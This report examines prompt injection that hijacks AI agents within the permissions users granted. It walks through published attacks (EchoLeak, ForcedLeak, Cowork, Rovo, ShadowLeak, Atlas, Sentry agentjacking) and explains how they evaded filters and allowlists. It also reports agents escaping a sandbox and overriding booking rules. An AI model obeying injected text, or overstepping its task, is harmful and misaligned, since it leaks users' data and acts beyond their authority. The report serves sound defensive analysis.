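# AI agents hijacked within the permissions their users granted: the risk that remains and how it is disclosed

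## Agents, granted permissions and the confused deputy

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and takes actions to carry out a user's task, using tools such as a mailbox, a web browser or a payment service. Users or their organisations deliberately grant the agent the access it needs. The work also requires the agent to read material that strangers wrote. Anyone who can email a mailbox that an agent sorts, or publish a page that an agent will visit, can try to steer the agent with instructions in the text. If the agent follows those instructions and forwards a confidential file, it uses mailbox rights that its user granted, so every check on its access rights passes.

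Engineers encountered a version of this problem in the 1970s, when a program overwrote a company's billing records. Since 1988 they have used the term "confused deputy" for a program tricked into using its authority by someone who lacks that authority. Conventional programs have a well-understood remedy, but it only partly carries over to agents because of how language models handle text.

### How an agent works

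*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that operate computer systems for people "by calling tools in a loop". Ordinary software, called the harness, runs the loop. It sends the model a text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model replies with text. If the reply is a tool call, which names a tool and gives values such as an address or an amount, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model for the next step.

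The model reaches the mailbox or the bank only through the harness or a tool, which holds the credentials (such as a password or an access token). The remote service accepts a request because the credential is valid. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, adds that a harness does not provide isolation by itself, which has to come from the environment it runs in and the controls around it.

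Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of the loop as

*aₜ* ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ)

The action *a* at step *t* is a sample from the model *f*, given the user's prompt *p*, the record *Tr* of earlier actions and their results, and the agent's stored memory *M*. In the paper's running example, a user asks a cooking assistant to find a healthy dinner recipe and order the ingredients. The assistant searches for recipes, asks which one the user prefers, checks the pantry and places an order. By that last step, *Tr* may contain a lot of text from recipe sites, all of which affects what the assistant orders. The notation separates the user's prompt from the other inputs, but the model receives *p*, *Tr* and *M* as one continuous sequence.

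### Instructions and data in one stream

Older software had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which programmers have largely fixed. An attacker types database commands into a web form that expects a name or a date, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that language models provide no way to make this separation. A model predicts the next token, a word or part of one, from all the tokens before it, and nothing in that mechanism marks some tokens as commands and others as data.

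Developers wrap each piece of text in markers that give its role, such as user's request or tool output, and train models to give tool output less weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well a model's internal activity reflects these markers. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on that activity while the model processed identical passages under different role markers, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the marker. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening and found that style affected the results more than the markers did. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85 per cent with the correct markers, 83 per cent with no markers, and 85 per cent when the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in the user's marker.

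The gardening test used a single open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, but the researchers found the same pattern in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time where the probes measured the least role confusion and 70 per cent where they measured the most. Better training can lower such rates by making a model less likely to obey the wrong text, but that is not equivalent to a rule that the database enforces on every query.

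Prompt injection exploits this weakness. The term dates from 2022. Here it means third-party text, placed in content the agent reads, that makes the agent act against or beyond the user's request. Security writers call this indirect injection because the attacker never addresses the agent as its user. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. An agent is hijacked when it is following injected instructions.

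Attacks that deceive the agent are now a greater worry than crude commands of that sort. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares prompt injection to phishing, with the model as the target instead of a person. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering. For example, a plausible business message may give the agent a plausible reason to look up an employee's details and submit them somewhere. A filter that must catch such a message faces "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie", often without the context it needs to decide.

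A further difficulty, which better lie detection would not remove, is that users often want an agent to act on what it reads. For example, a cooking assistant should follow a recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F, even though a stranger wrote it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both, which is helpful even though the user didn't ask for the second summary. The researchers distinguish this from an attack by where the text the agent acted on came from and how much it changed the task.

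Siu and colleagues formalise the same idea as a test with two conditions. An indirect injection has occurred when an instruction that caused an action came from outside the set of authenticated users and systems, and the action does not serve the user's objective. The baking temperature meets only the first condition and is harmless. A customer's email that gets a summarising agent to send all customer data to an outside address meets both. The researchers present these conditions as ideals that real defences can only approximate, because nobody can yet determine from a model which sentence caused which action.

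One of Siu and colleagues' own examples is inconsistent with their definition. A recipe page contains the words "use payment method ending in 9876", and the cooking assistant pays with that card. They count this as a violation because only the user may choose the card, even though the purchase helps make the dinner. Under their formula, however, an outside instruction is not a violation if the resulting action serves the user's objective, so this purchase would not count as one. The inconsistency matters because an attacker does best by keeping the purpose of a legitimate action and changing one detail, such as the card, the recipient or the account number. Whether the agent has then gone beyond the user's request depends on which details the user was willing to let strangers choose, and users seldom specify this.

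### Permission and task authority

An agent's granted permission is the access to data or actions that the user or their organisation has knowingly given it. This is usually broader than its task authority, which is what the user's current task entitles it to do.

OpenAI's guide illustrates the gap with an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. Even if the agent is allowed to pay that vendor and the amount is within its limit, the renewal falls outside its task because it commits the organisation to a contract. As the guide puts it, "A runtime credential is not task authority". An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask somebody, and conventional software would stop because it has no rule for the case. The agent may infer that renewing helps with the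 invoices, and pay.

Security engineers have long recommended least privilege, which means granting a program only the permissions its task needs. This is feasible for a phone app, because the app does a fixed set of things and its developer can list the permissions in advance. The permissions an agent needs become known only when the user states the task, often in vague language. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to comment on a GitLab issue, saying that someone is working on it. For that task, the agent should be able to open the issue and write in its comment box, but touch nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and it may already have hostile text in its context from the first task. Organisations therefore grant access broad enough for all the tasks they expect, which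 gives the agent more access than it needs for any one of them.

The gap is harder to police because an agent system divides the work. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the component that picks the action, the user who asked for the work, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request can be four separate parties. The service can check who is calling (authentication), but a valid token does not show whether the user's task allows the call (authorisation).

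In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three widely available toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit for payments. All three let developers decide which tools an agent may use, but by default, none checked the values in each call against a policy before running it. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant account, a compromised model's output contained a call to redirect payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's standard path ran it, because the account number had the right format and the agent was allowed to use the tool. Unless developers add the check themselves, an agent permitted to update payout accounts may be able to change them to any correctly formatted account.

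### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of such a failure. It recounts what Hardy calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory named SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about the use of language features to STAT, a file in the same directory. Ordinary users weren't allowed to write there, so the operators gave the compiler a "home files license" to write to any file in its own directory. The directory also held BILL, which contained the company's billing information.

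A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler tried to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found the licence, and opened the file. Debugging text replaced the billing information, even though each component had worked as its programmers intended.

Hardy considers and rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in another directory, but people had good reasons to send output to other directories. It could refuse files in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access there, and the name SYSX did not yet exist when the programmers wrote the output code. It could refuse BILL by name, but BILL was not the only sensitive file. The output code was correct when it was written and became wrong, without being changed, when the operators gave the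 compiler its licence. Anyone who connects an agent to a new service repeats that step. Letting an agent read strangers' email is fairly harmless until the same agent can also make payments.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. Its user gave it the right to write the user's own files, and its licence gave it the right to write in SYSX. The compiler could not specify which authority it was using for a given write. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" and open the debugging file explicitly under the user's authority, so that a request for BILL would fail. This worked for two authorities but did not generalise, because some applications soon needed more than two and there were other kinds of authority besides access to files.

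The remedy Hardy came to favour is the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wants debugging output supplies one for the file that should receive it. The compiler uses its own capability to write statistics and the user's to write debugging output. A user who has no right to write to the billing file has no capability for it to supply, and the file's name alone grants no access. Nobody needs to list forbidden files or write rules about directories, because whatever identifies a file to the compiler also carries the user's authority to write to it.

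### When the deputy chooses the object

Hardy's story takes for granted that the compiler writes statistics at one place in its code and debugging output at another. His remedy works because this lets a programmer decide in advance which token each write uses. A malicious user can choose which file to name, but nothing they type can change the purpose of a write or the token assigned to it.

In an agent, the model decides at run time which tool to use, on which object and for what purpose, and it bases these decisions on text that may include an attacker's. Suppose an agent holds a separate, unforgeable capability for paying each of forty vendors. Hostile text cannot give it a forty-first, but it can lead the agent to use one of the forty to pay an invoice that nobody should pay. The agent would then be using a valid token for a vendor it is allowed to pay. Joining authority to the name guarantees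 that the agent is entitled to use whatever object it picks, but not that it should have picked that object.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) locates this limit by building the remedy and attacking it. The system turns the user's task into a capability that fixes the purpose, the kinds of data, the operations and the permitted destinations. Software outside the model checks every action against that capability, and an agent that hands part of the work to another agent cannot pass on more authority than it has. The researchers wrote 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the permissions the agent already had. The system stopped every attempt to send data to a destination outside the grant. The three attacks that succeeded all involved an agent reviewing code for an undisclosed security flaw. The agent's proper task was to post a comment in a repository that outsiders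 could read, and the attacker had it include the secret in that comment.

They also prove that no adjustment of such a check would have helped. The proof covers any check that considers who is acting, for what purpose, with what kind of data, by what operation, towards which destination and under whose delegation, but ignores the content and quantity of what the agent sends. If the task authorises a destination that outsiders can read, the check permits a harmless message to it, since the task requires that message. A message containing a secret is identical in every respect the check considers, so the check permits that too, and outsiders can read the secret.

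The short proof concerns leaks through visible channels, but the reasoning extends to payments, because a check on payee and amount returns the same answer whether an approved vendor has earned the money or the debt was made up in an injected message. The capability remedy is still useful. In the experiments, it blocked everything the user had not granted, whatever the model proposed.

David C argues that prompt injection is better understood as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy" than as another form of code injection. Programmers can find and fix the flaw in a classical confused deputy, but a language model is confusable because its usefulness depends on letting arbitrary text shape what happens next. He therefore recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and considering not using a model at all where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

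David C hedges the word "inherently". He writes that he would "argue" the point, that full mitigation "may never" arrive, and that he is speaking of current models. Probe experiments by Ye and colleagues support him for the models they tested, because the role labels that developers rely on did not hold up inside those models. Christodorescu and colleagues treat separating instructions from data as an open research problem, and no one has proved that a future design could not achieve it. Even perfect separation would not resolve the cases of the baking temperature and the linked GitLab issue, where the user wants outside text to guide the agent. The diagnosis therefore combines an empirical claim about today's models with an observation about what people use agents for, which is likely to hold for longer.

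### What counts as in-scope misuse

In-scope misuse occurs when a hijacked agent does harm with permissions it legitimately holds. Text from a third party must be steering the agent against or beyond its user's request, and each harmful action must lie within access that someone knowingly granted. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of authorisation in systems of several agents, describes the same situation: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Like the NCSC post, it calls this a "confused deputy". Siu and colleagues reserve that term for a case closer to Hardy's, in which an authenticated user gets an agent to fetch something the user has no right to see, such as every employee's salary. The attacker in that case is the user, whereas in in-scope misuse the attacker is an outsider and the user is typically the victim.

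The category deserves its own name because the usual alarms don't detect it. Anthropic's May 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* notes that once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call". Real incidents have followed this pattern. Several other kinds of failure look similar but need different fixes, so it is worth testing the definition against them.

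A sandbox escape is outside the scope of this report. A sandbox is ordinary software that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, and Anthropic reports that its Claude models have occasionally "helpfully" escaped one to finish a task. There was no attacker, and nobody had granted the access. An escape on an attacker's instructions would also be out of scope, because a boundary that should have held failed, and engineers can fix it. A single attack may start in scope and then move out of it. If injected text leads an agent to use its ordinary permission to edit files to change its own settings, and the change gives it new powers, then the edit is in-scope misuse and whatever the agent does with the new powers is privilege escalation.

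*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, treats the theft of an agent's keys as impersonation. The thief acts under the agent's identity and the agent plays no part, so the thief's use of the keys falls outside the definition. Short-lived or well-protected keys are the defence against it. The theft itself may still have been in-scope misuse, if a hijacked agent read a key it was entitled to read and emailed it to the attacker through a mailbox it was entitled to use.

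Misuse of an over-broad grant also falls inside the definition, provided that the attacker worked by steering the agent. In an example from the same guidance, an organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to make the agent alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks legitimate throughout. The organisation arguably made a mistake in granting so much access, but the agent still acted within the permissions it was given.

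Tran-Truong and colleagues measured the effect of such a mistake by keeping the same monitor and varying only the initial grant. With the narrowest grant that allowed the work, none of 45 attacks succeeded. When they added one external web address to the permitted destinations for convenience, 30 of the 45 succeeded, even though the monitor enforced its policy correctly each time.

This report covers the abuse of access that users knowingly granted. The Australian Signals Directorate also lists misconfiguration and "unintended role inheritance" among the ways agents come to hold excessive access. Access that nobody meant to give is an ordinary access-control fault, and its abuse is outside the scope of this report. A user who clicks through a permission screen without reading it is a borderline case, but the click has to count as a grant because every later check will treat it as one.

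Agents also overstep without an attacker. Examples are the lapsing subscription and a variant of the cooking assistant in which Siu and colleagues have it buy a new skillet because the recipe recommends one. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant whose user wanted gym classes. The assistant changed a booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. In these cases the agent exceeds the authority its task gives it, and sometimes its permissions too, but no third party is exploiting it, so they fall outside the risk this report covers. An agent's own errors are undirected and many will be minor, whereas an attacker looks for the most damaging action the permissions allow, words the message to produce it, and tries again after a failure. A record of few accidents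 is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will fare under attack, even though the same spending limit would contain both.

The hardest case is the user who passes on the attacker's words. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, in an internal exercise, sent an employee an email with a ready-made prompt and a request to run it in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Among routine setup steps the prompt asked the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. Over 25 repetitions the agent complied 24 times. Anthropic calls this direct prompt injection, since the instructions came through the user. (Siu and colleagues use that term for something else again, a user who tells an agent to set aside its developer's rules.)

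An attack in which a third party deceives a user into giving an agent harmful instructions narrowly fails to count as in-scope misuse, because the agent did what its user's request said. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. There is still a case for counting it, since a third party wrote the text, the agent used access it really had, and the harm is the same. A defence that compares the agent's actions with the user's request cannot detect this attack, because the two match, but it might detect an attack that uses a hidden line in a web page. Controls on which files the agent can open and which addresses it can contact work equally well against both, because they do not depend on who made the request.

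In a hypothetical example of the central case, a company deliberately allows an assistant to read its mailbox and pay approved vendors up to $5,000 each and $20,000 a day. Anyone who knows the company's email address can send text that the assistant will read.

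## Documented ways hijacked agents have used legitimate access

Some real products closely resemble the assistant in that example. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly shown that an email, a web form or an uploaded file can make a commercial agent act against its user, mostly through access the user had granted. In most published cases, the attacker obtains information. In others, the attacker gets the agent to do something its user would never have requested, such as deleting mail, or to run commands on the user's computer. Nearly all the well-documented cases are demonstrations that researchers built, tested and reported to the developer. Evidence of attacks in real use is more limited and comes mainly from scans of the public web.

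### Data sent out through approved channels

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to read the data and then send it somewhere. Users explicitly grant permission to read the data, but sending it often relies on a feature nobody thought of as a way to send anything, such as displaying a picture.

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software, which can read any email or file that its user can read. The security company Aim Security built the attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025) retrace it step by step in *EchoLeak*. The attacker first emails an employee. When the employee later asks Copilot about something else, such as a project, Copilot's search for relevant material brings the attacker's email into the model's context alongside internal documents. Instructions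 in the email lead the model to write the most sensitive details it can see into the web address of an image in its answer. The chat window tries to load the image as soon as it displays the answer, and this request sends the details outside the organization without the employee having clicked on anything.

Three safeguards should have prevented this. Microsoft ran a classifier to detect injected instructions, but Aim had worded the email as an ordinary request to its human recipient. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The chat window loaded images only from approved domains, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches a preview of whatever address it receives, so the request went to Teams, which contacted the attacker's server. The email also told Copilot not to mention it as a source. At most,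 the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and it became public in June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the international catalogue of software flaws. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes the overlooked link format and embedded images from incoming outside content. Organisations can reportedly also keep outside email away from Copilot in some settings, though this makes its answers less complete. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

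Only part of the EchoLeak attack stayed within the permissions users had granted. Copilot collected the data by reading mail and files, which users had allowed it to do. Sending the data out, however, depended on a gap in a link filter and a Teams service that would fetch any address, both ordinary defects that can be fixed in the usual ways. It is harder to fix the fact that Copilot reads strangers' email alongside confidential documents, because many users want it to do so.

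Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for building business agents, had a similar weakness. The Hacker News (2025) describes the attack, which Noma Security named ForcedLeak. Many Salesforce customers put a contact form on their public website, and whatever a visitor types there becomes a sales lead in the customer database. Noma placed instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent to process incoming leads, the agent followed the hidden instructions as well as the employee's request. It looked up sensitive information about leads, which it had permission to do, and sent that information out in a request for an image.

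An allowlist of trusted domains should have blocked that request, but it still contained a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had expired and which anyone could buy for as little as $5. The request went to that domain, so the check let the data through. Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce recovered the domain and, on 8 September, began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for everything its agents send, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. This is a stricter form of the control that failed, and it still relies on someone noticing when a trusted domain changes owners.

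Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folder its user has chosen and contact only approved addresses. Those addresses include the interface through which software reaches Anthropic's models, because Cowork does not function without it. Someone outside the company found that a malicious file in the folder could carry hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to upload them to Anthropic's file storage. The software that screens outgoing traffic checked only the destination, so it allowed the upload. Anthropic writes that the data was exfiltrated even though the sandbox "worked perfectly."

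The case reverses Hardy's story of the compiler, which used its own authority on a file that somebody else had named. Claude used somebody else's authority to give away files that its own user had entrusted to it. Anthropic's servers had no basis for rejecting the transfer, since the key was valid and its owner was entitled to store files in that account.

To fix this, Anthropic added a second check inside the virtual machine. It intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that machine, so a key from a planted file no longer works. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. The check has to run inside the machine because the servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that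 address. By that standard, it had unintentionally been permitting uploads to any Anthropic account.

A more recent demonstration involves Rovo, an agent that works across Atlassian's products, including Jira, where teams track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who uploads a backlog management guide containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches the tickets and documents, as the job requires, then opens an address on the attacker's website that includes their contents. The attacker reads them in the site's visitor logs. Rovo's tool for opening web pages accepted any address the agent composed, and nobody had to approve the step.

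The attack worked even when an organisation had turned off web search for Rovo, because that setting removed the search function but left the tool that opens the results. The attack counts as in-scope misuse if the organisation left web search on, knowingly letting its agent visit websites, but the leak is an ordinary access-control fault if the organisation had tried to withhold that access by turning web search off. PromptArmor, a security company, reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and received a case number and thanks. After several follow-ups went unanswered, it published its findings more than two months later, while Rovo was still vulnerable.

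### Instructions that resemble ordinary work

In the Rovo and Cowork attacks, the hostile text was hidden from the user. Hostile text can also escape notice by looking like ordinary work. OpenAI has published most of an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring, and two of its action items are routine office chores. The rest leads the agent to find an employee's name and address in the mailbox and submit them to what it presents as a compliance system, and states that the agent is authorised to do so.

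In OpenAI's testing, the email worked 50 per cent of the time. The user had asked the agent to do deep research on the day's emails and check every source that might have information about a new employee process, so a message about employee records that pointed to a further source fit the request. The user had connected a mailbox and allowed the agent to browse the web, and the harmful step was visiting a web address, which research agents do constantly. OpenAI reports that products that screen incoming text for injections do not usually catch attacks this well developed.

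The details match those of ShadowLeak, an attack by the security company Radware on ChatGPT's Deep Research mode. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* reports that Radware needed a long period of trial and error to make the request look legitimate, steer the agent towards one particular browsing tool and tell it to try again after failures. The finished version succeeded every time. Radware's 100 per cent and OpenAI's 50 per cent probably differ because the two companies tested under different conditions, and neither gives the number of attempts. The higher figure is more worrying for users, since an attacker can also keep revising a message before sending it to a real target.

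Radware reported the attack in June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in August and marked it as resolved in early September. OpenAI has since described a safeguard called Safe Url, which detects when an agent is about to send a third party something it learned during the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. OpenAI says most attacks of this type that it knows of fail before reaching this safeguard, because the model's training leads it to refuse.

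In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs, a much higher rate than in OpenAI's test. The gap does not measure how much resistance training adds, because the two tests used different models and tasks. The higher rate is still to be expected, because ChatGPT had to mistake a stranger's email for part of its assignment, whereas Claude's instructions came from its user.

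After the exercise, staff shared the prompt that had worked on Slack, the company's internal chat service, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read Slack. The text had first reached Claude through a deceived user, but now other agents could find it without a user's involvement, which would make it an indirect injection. The team added a unique marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

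### Actions the user never wanted

An attacker can do damage without receiving anything. OpenAI demonstrated this with Atlas, its web browser, whose agent mode clicks and types on websites where the user is logged in. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacking model could try each draft attack on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's reasoning, and revise the draft before settling on a final version.

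One documented attack began with an email planted in the user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent opened the planted email, treated its contents as instructions and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

The user had given the agent permission to send email from the mailbox, so the mail service handled the resignation as ordinary mail between colleagues. Tight enough restrictions on outside destinations could have stopped every leak described above, but not this email, because the chief executive is a legitimate recipient of an employee's mail. Atlas is also supposed to ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, including sending email, and OpenAI does not explain how the resignation got past that step in its demonstration. OpenAI responded by giving all Atlas users a new version of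 the model, trained against the attacks it had discovered, and strengthening the safeguards around it. The new model is less likely to obey such an email, but if it does, the agent can still send a letter to the chief executive.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a destructive attack found while testing an extension that lets Claude operate the Chrome browser. The user had asked Claude to process their inbox. One email, posing as a message from the user's employer, asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude selected the user's emails and deleted them without asking. Deleting mail is a normal part of tidying an inbox, so neither the browser nor the mail service had grounds to refuse. Because the attack sent no data out of the mailbox, a control on outgoing data would not have caught it.

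The deletion attack was one of 123 test cases, covering 29 attack scenarios, that Anthropic ran before a pilot with 1,000 users in August 2025. Anthropic tested a mode in which Claude acts without asking for approval at most steps. New safeguards reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6 per cent to 11.2 per cent. They included revised standing instructions for the model and a block on high-risk categories of website, such as financial services. They also stopped the deletion attack, which Claude now identified as probable phishing. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as instructions in invisible form fields, the success rate fell from 35.7 per cent to zero.

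Later models do much better on the original tests. *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from Anthropic, reports that none of the attacks from the pilot-era evaluation succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even with the additional detection software switched off. This improvement matters because users will meet plenty of old and copied attacks. It gives less assurance about new attacks written with these models in mind, because Anthropic had known the tested attacks since the pilot.

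### Commands run on a developer's machine

Programming agents can run commands on the developer's computer, which is an especially powerful permission. In June 2026 Tenet Security, an AI agent security company, showed how a stranger could exploit this permission through Sentry, a popular service that collects error reports from running software. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the method. Websites that use Sentry contain a public identifier that lets visitors' browsers submit error reports. Anyone can copy the identifier and submit a false report formatted to look like Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer asks the agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent fetches the report and runs the recommended command with all the developer's privileges.

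Tenet confirmed the weakness against more than 100 real targets and reports an 85 per cent success rate across the most popular programming agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It found at least 2,388 organisations whose identifiers would accept false reports. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not prevent the attack. Security software on the developer's machine did not help either, because programming agents routinely run commands. The attack counts as in-scope misuse because the developer chose to let the agent run commands.

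Two other flaws in Anthropic's products had similar consequences but were easier to repair. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running an attacker's code before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a settings file in a downloaded project took effect as the program started, before the user was asked whether they trusted the folder. Claude Code now reads such files only after the user answers. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that any other browser extension could forge a user's click and start one of nine built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, causing it to read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Claude for Chrome never checked whether a click was real (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*).

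Both flaws can be fixed, because in each the software skipped a check it could have made. Nobody had granted the settings file any authority, and a program can tell a forged click from a real one. In the Sentry case, however, the developer had asked the agent to read the error reports and act on them, and the false report arrived through the same channel and in the same format as the true ones. The same difficulty affects AGENTS.md, a file in which software projects leave guidance for programming agents. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports an attack that uses a hostile version of this file. Developers generally want their agents to obey the file, so telling agents to treat its contents as mere data would defeat its purpose.

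### Attacks seen in use

These cases show what is possible against real products, but the published accounts include no identified victim of a criminal attack. To learn how common real attempts are, several groups have searched the web for planted instructions.

Google published the largest such search in April 2026. It used an archive of two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, and covered blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media. SecurityWeek reports that Google's researchers looked for known patterns of injected text, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false matches. These were the main obstacle, because much of the suspicious text Google found came from research papers, educational posts and security articles about prompt injection that quote examples of it.

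The genuine injections included pranks, helpful guidance for AI agents, and attempts to keep agents off a site or influence search results. Some were malicious, including a small number that tried to make an agent send out data. One of these asked for a computer's password file and login keys. Google saw no significant quantity of advanced attacks, such as the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the company's view that this suggested attackers had not yet used that research on a large scale.

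Another study from the same month, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), used three data sources to confirm injections on thousands of pages and hosts. Most came from a fairly small number of recurring templates, and the rest were a long tail of rare variants. The researchers infer that prompt injection is becoming a reusable practice. Copied text should be easier for filters to recognise, but copying also lets people with no particular skill plant injections.

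Reports from later in 2026 suggest that criminals have become more interested in indirect prompt injection. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. By August, criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against agents, according to Underhill (2026) in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. Google's April scan may therefore understate current activity.

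One of the best-documented real-world cases came from a large company with no evident intent to steal. In early December 2026, a developer in China was querying his Alibaba Cloud account through an AI agent and the provider's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some queries began returning a long English passage instead of results. The passage asked the agent for the computer's login name and public internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, operating instructions and available tools. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) notes that the queries needed none of this information.

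The developer found that the text came over a connection with a valid certificate for the provider's own domain, which suggests that it came from the service itself and not from a tampered copy of the tool. Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent such prompts. It said they were a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and promised to stop using prompts this way. The request rate does not fully explain the behaviour, because the developer could also get the text with a single request that carried the tool's identifier. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. The developer handed over nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent complied.

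Whatever the company's motive, this was an attempted prompt injection, and it came through a tool the developer had good reason to trust. The certificate proved who sent it, but that would not have helped an agent decide whether to follow the injected instructions.

None of this shows how often agents are hijacked in practice. A web scan can count pages with hostile text but cannot detect which agents visited them or what the agents did next. It also misses most of the places where researchers put hostile text in their demonstrations. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak arrived in private mailboxes, ForcedLeak in a sales database, and the Cowork and Rovo attacks in files passed to an agent. Only the developers and the organisations that run the agents could look for hostile text there.

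### What the logs record

Those organisations would have trouble finding it afterwards. A typical log entry records the account, credential and service involved in a request, and whether the request succeeded. When a hijacked agent stays within its permissions, all of these fields look normal. In the Cowork case, Anthropic's servers recorded a successful upload with a valid key. ShadowLeak sent its data from OpenAI's computers, so the transfer might not appear in the records of the user's browser or the company's security software, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out. A Rovo user who reopened the conversation would see only the suggested changes to the tickets.

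Isolating an agent can make its actions harder to monitor. Companies evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why their monitoring software could not show what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that confines Claude also keeps that software out, so the software detects only a single sealed process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this falls short of live monitoring.

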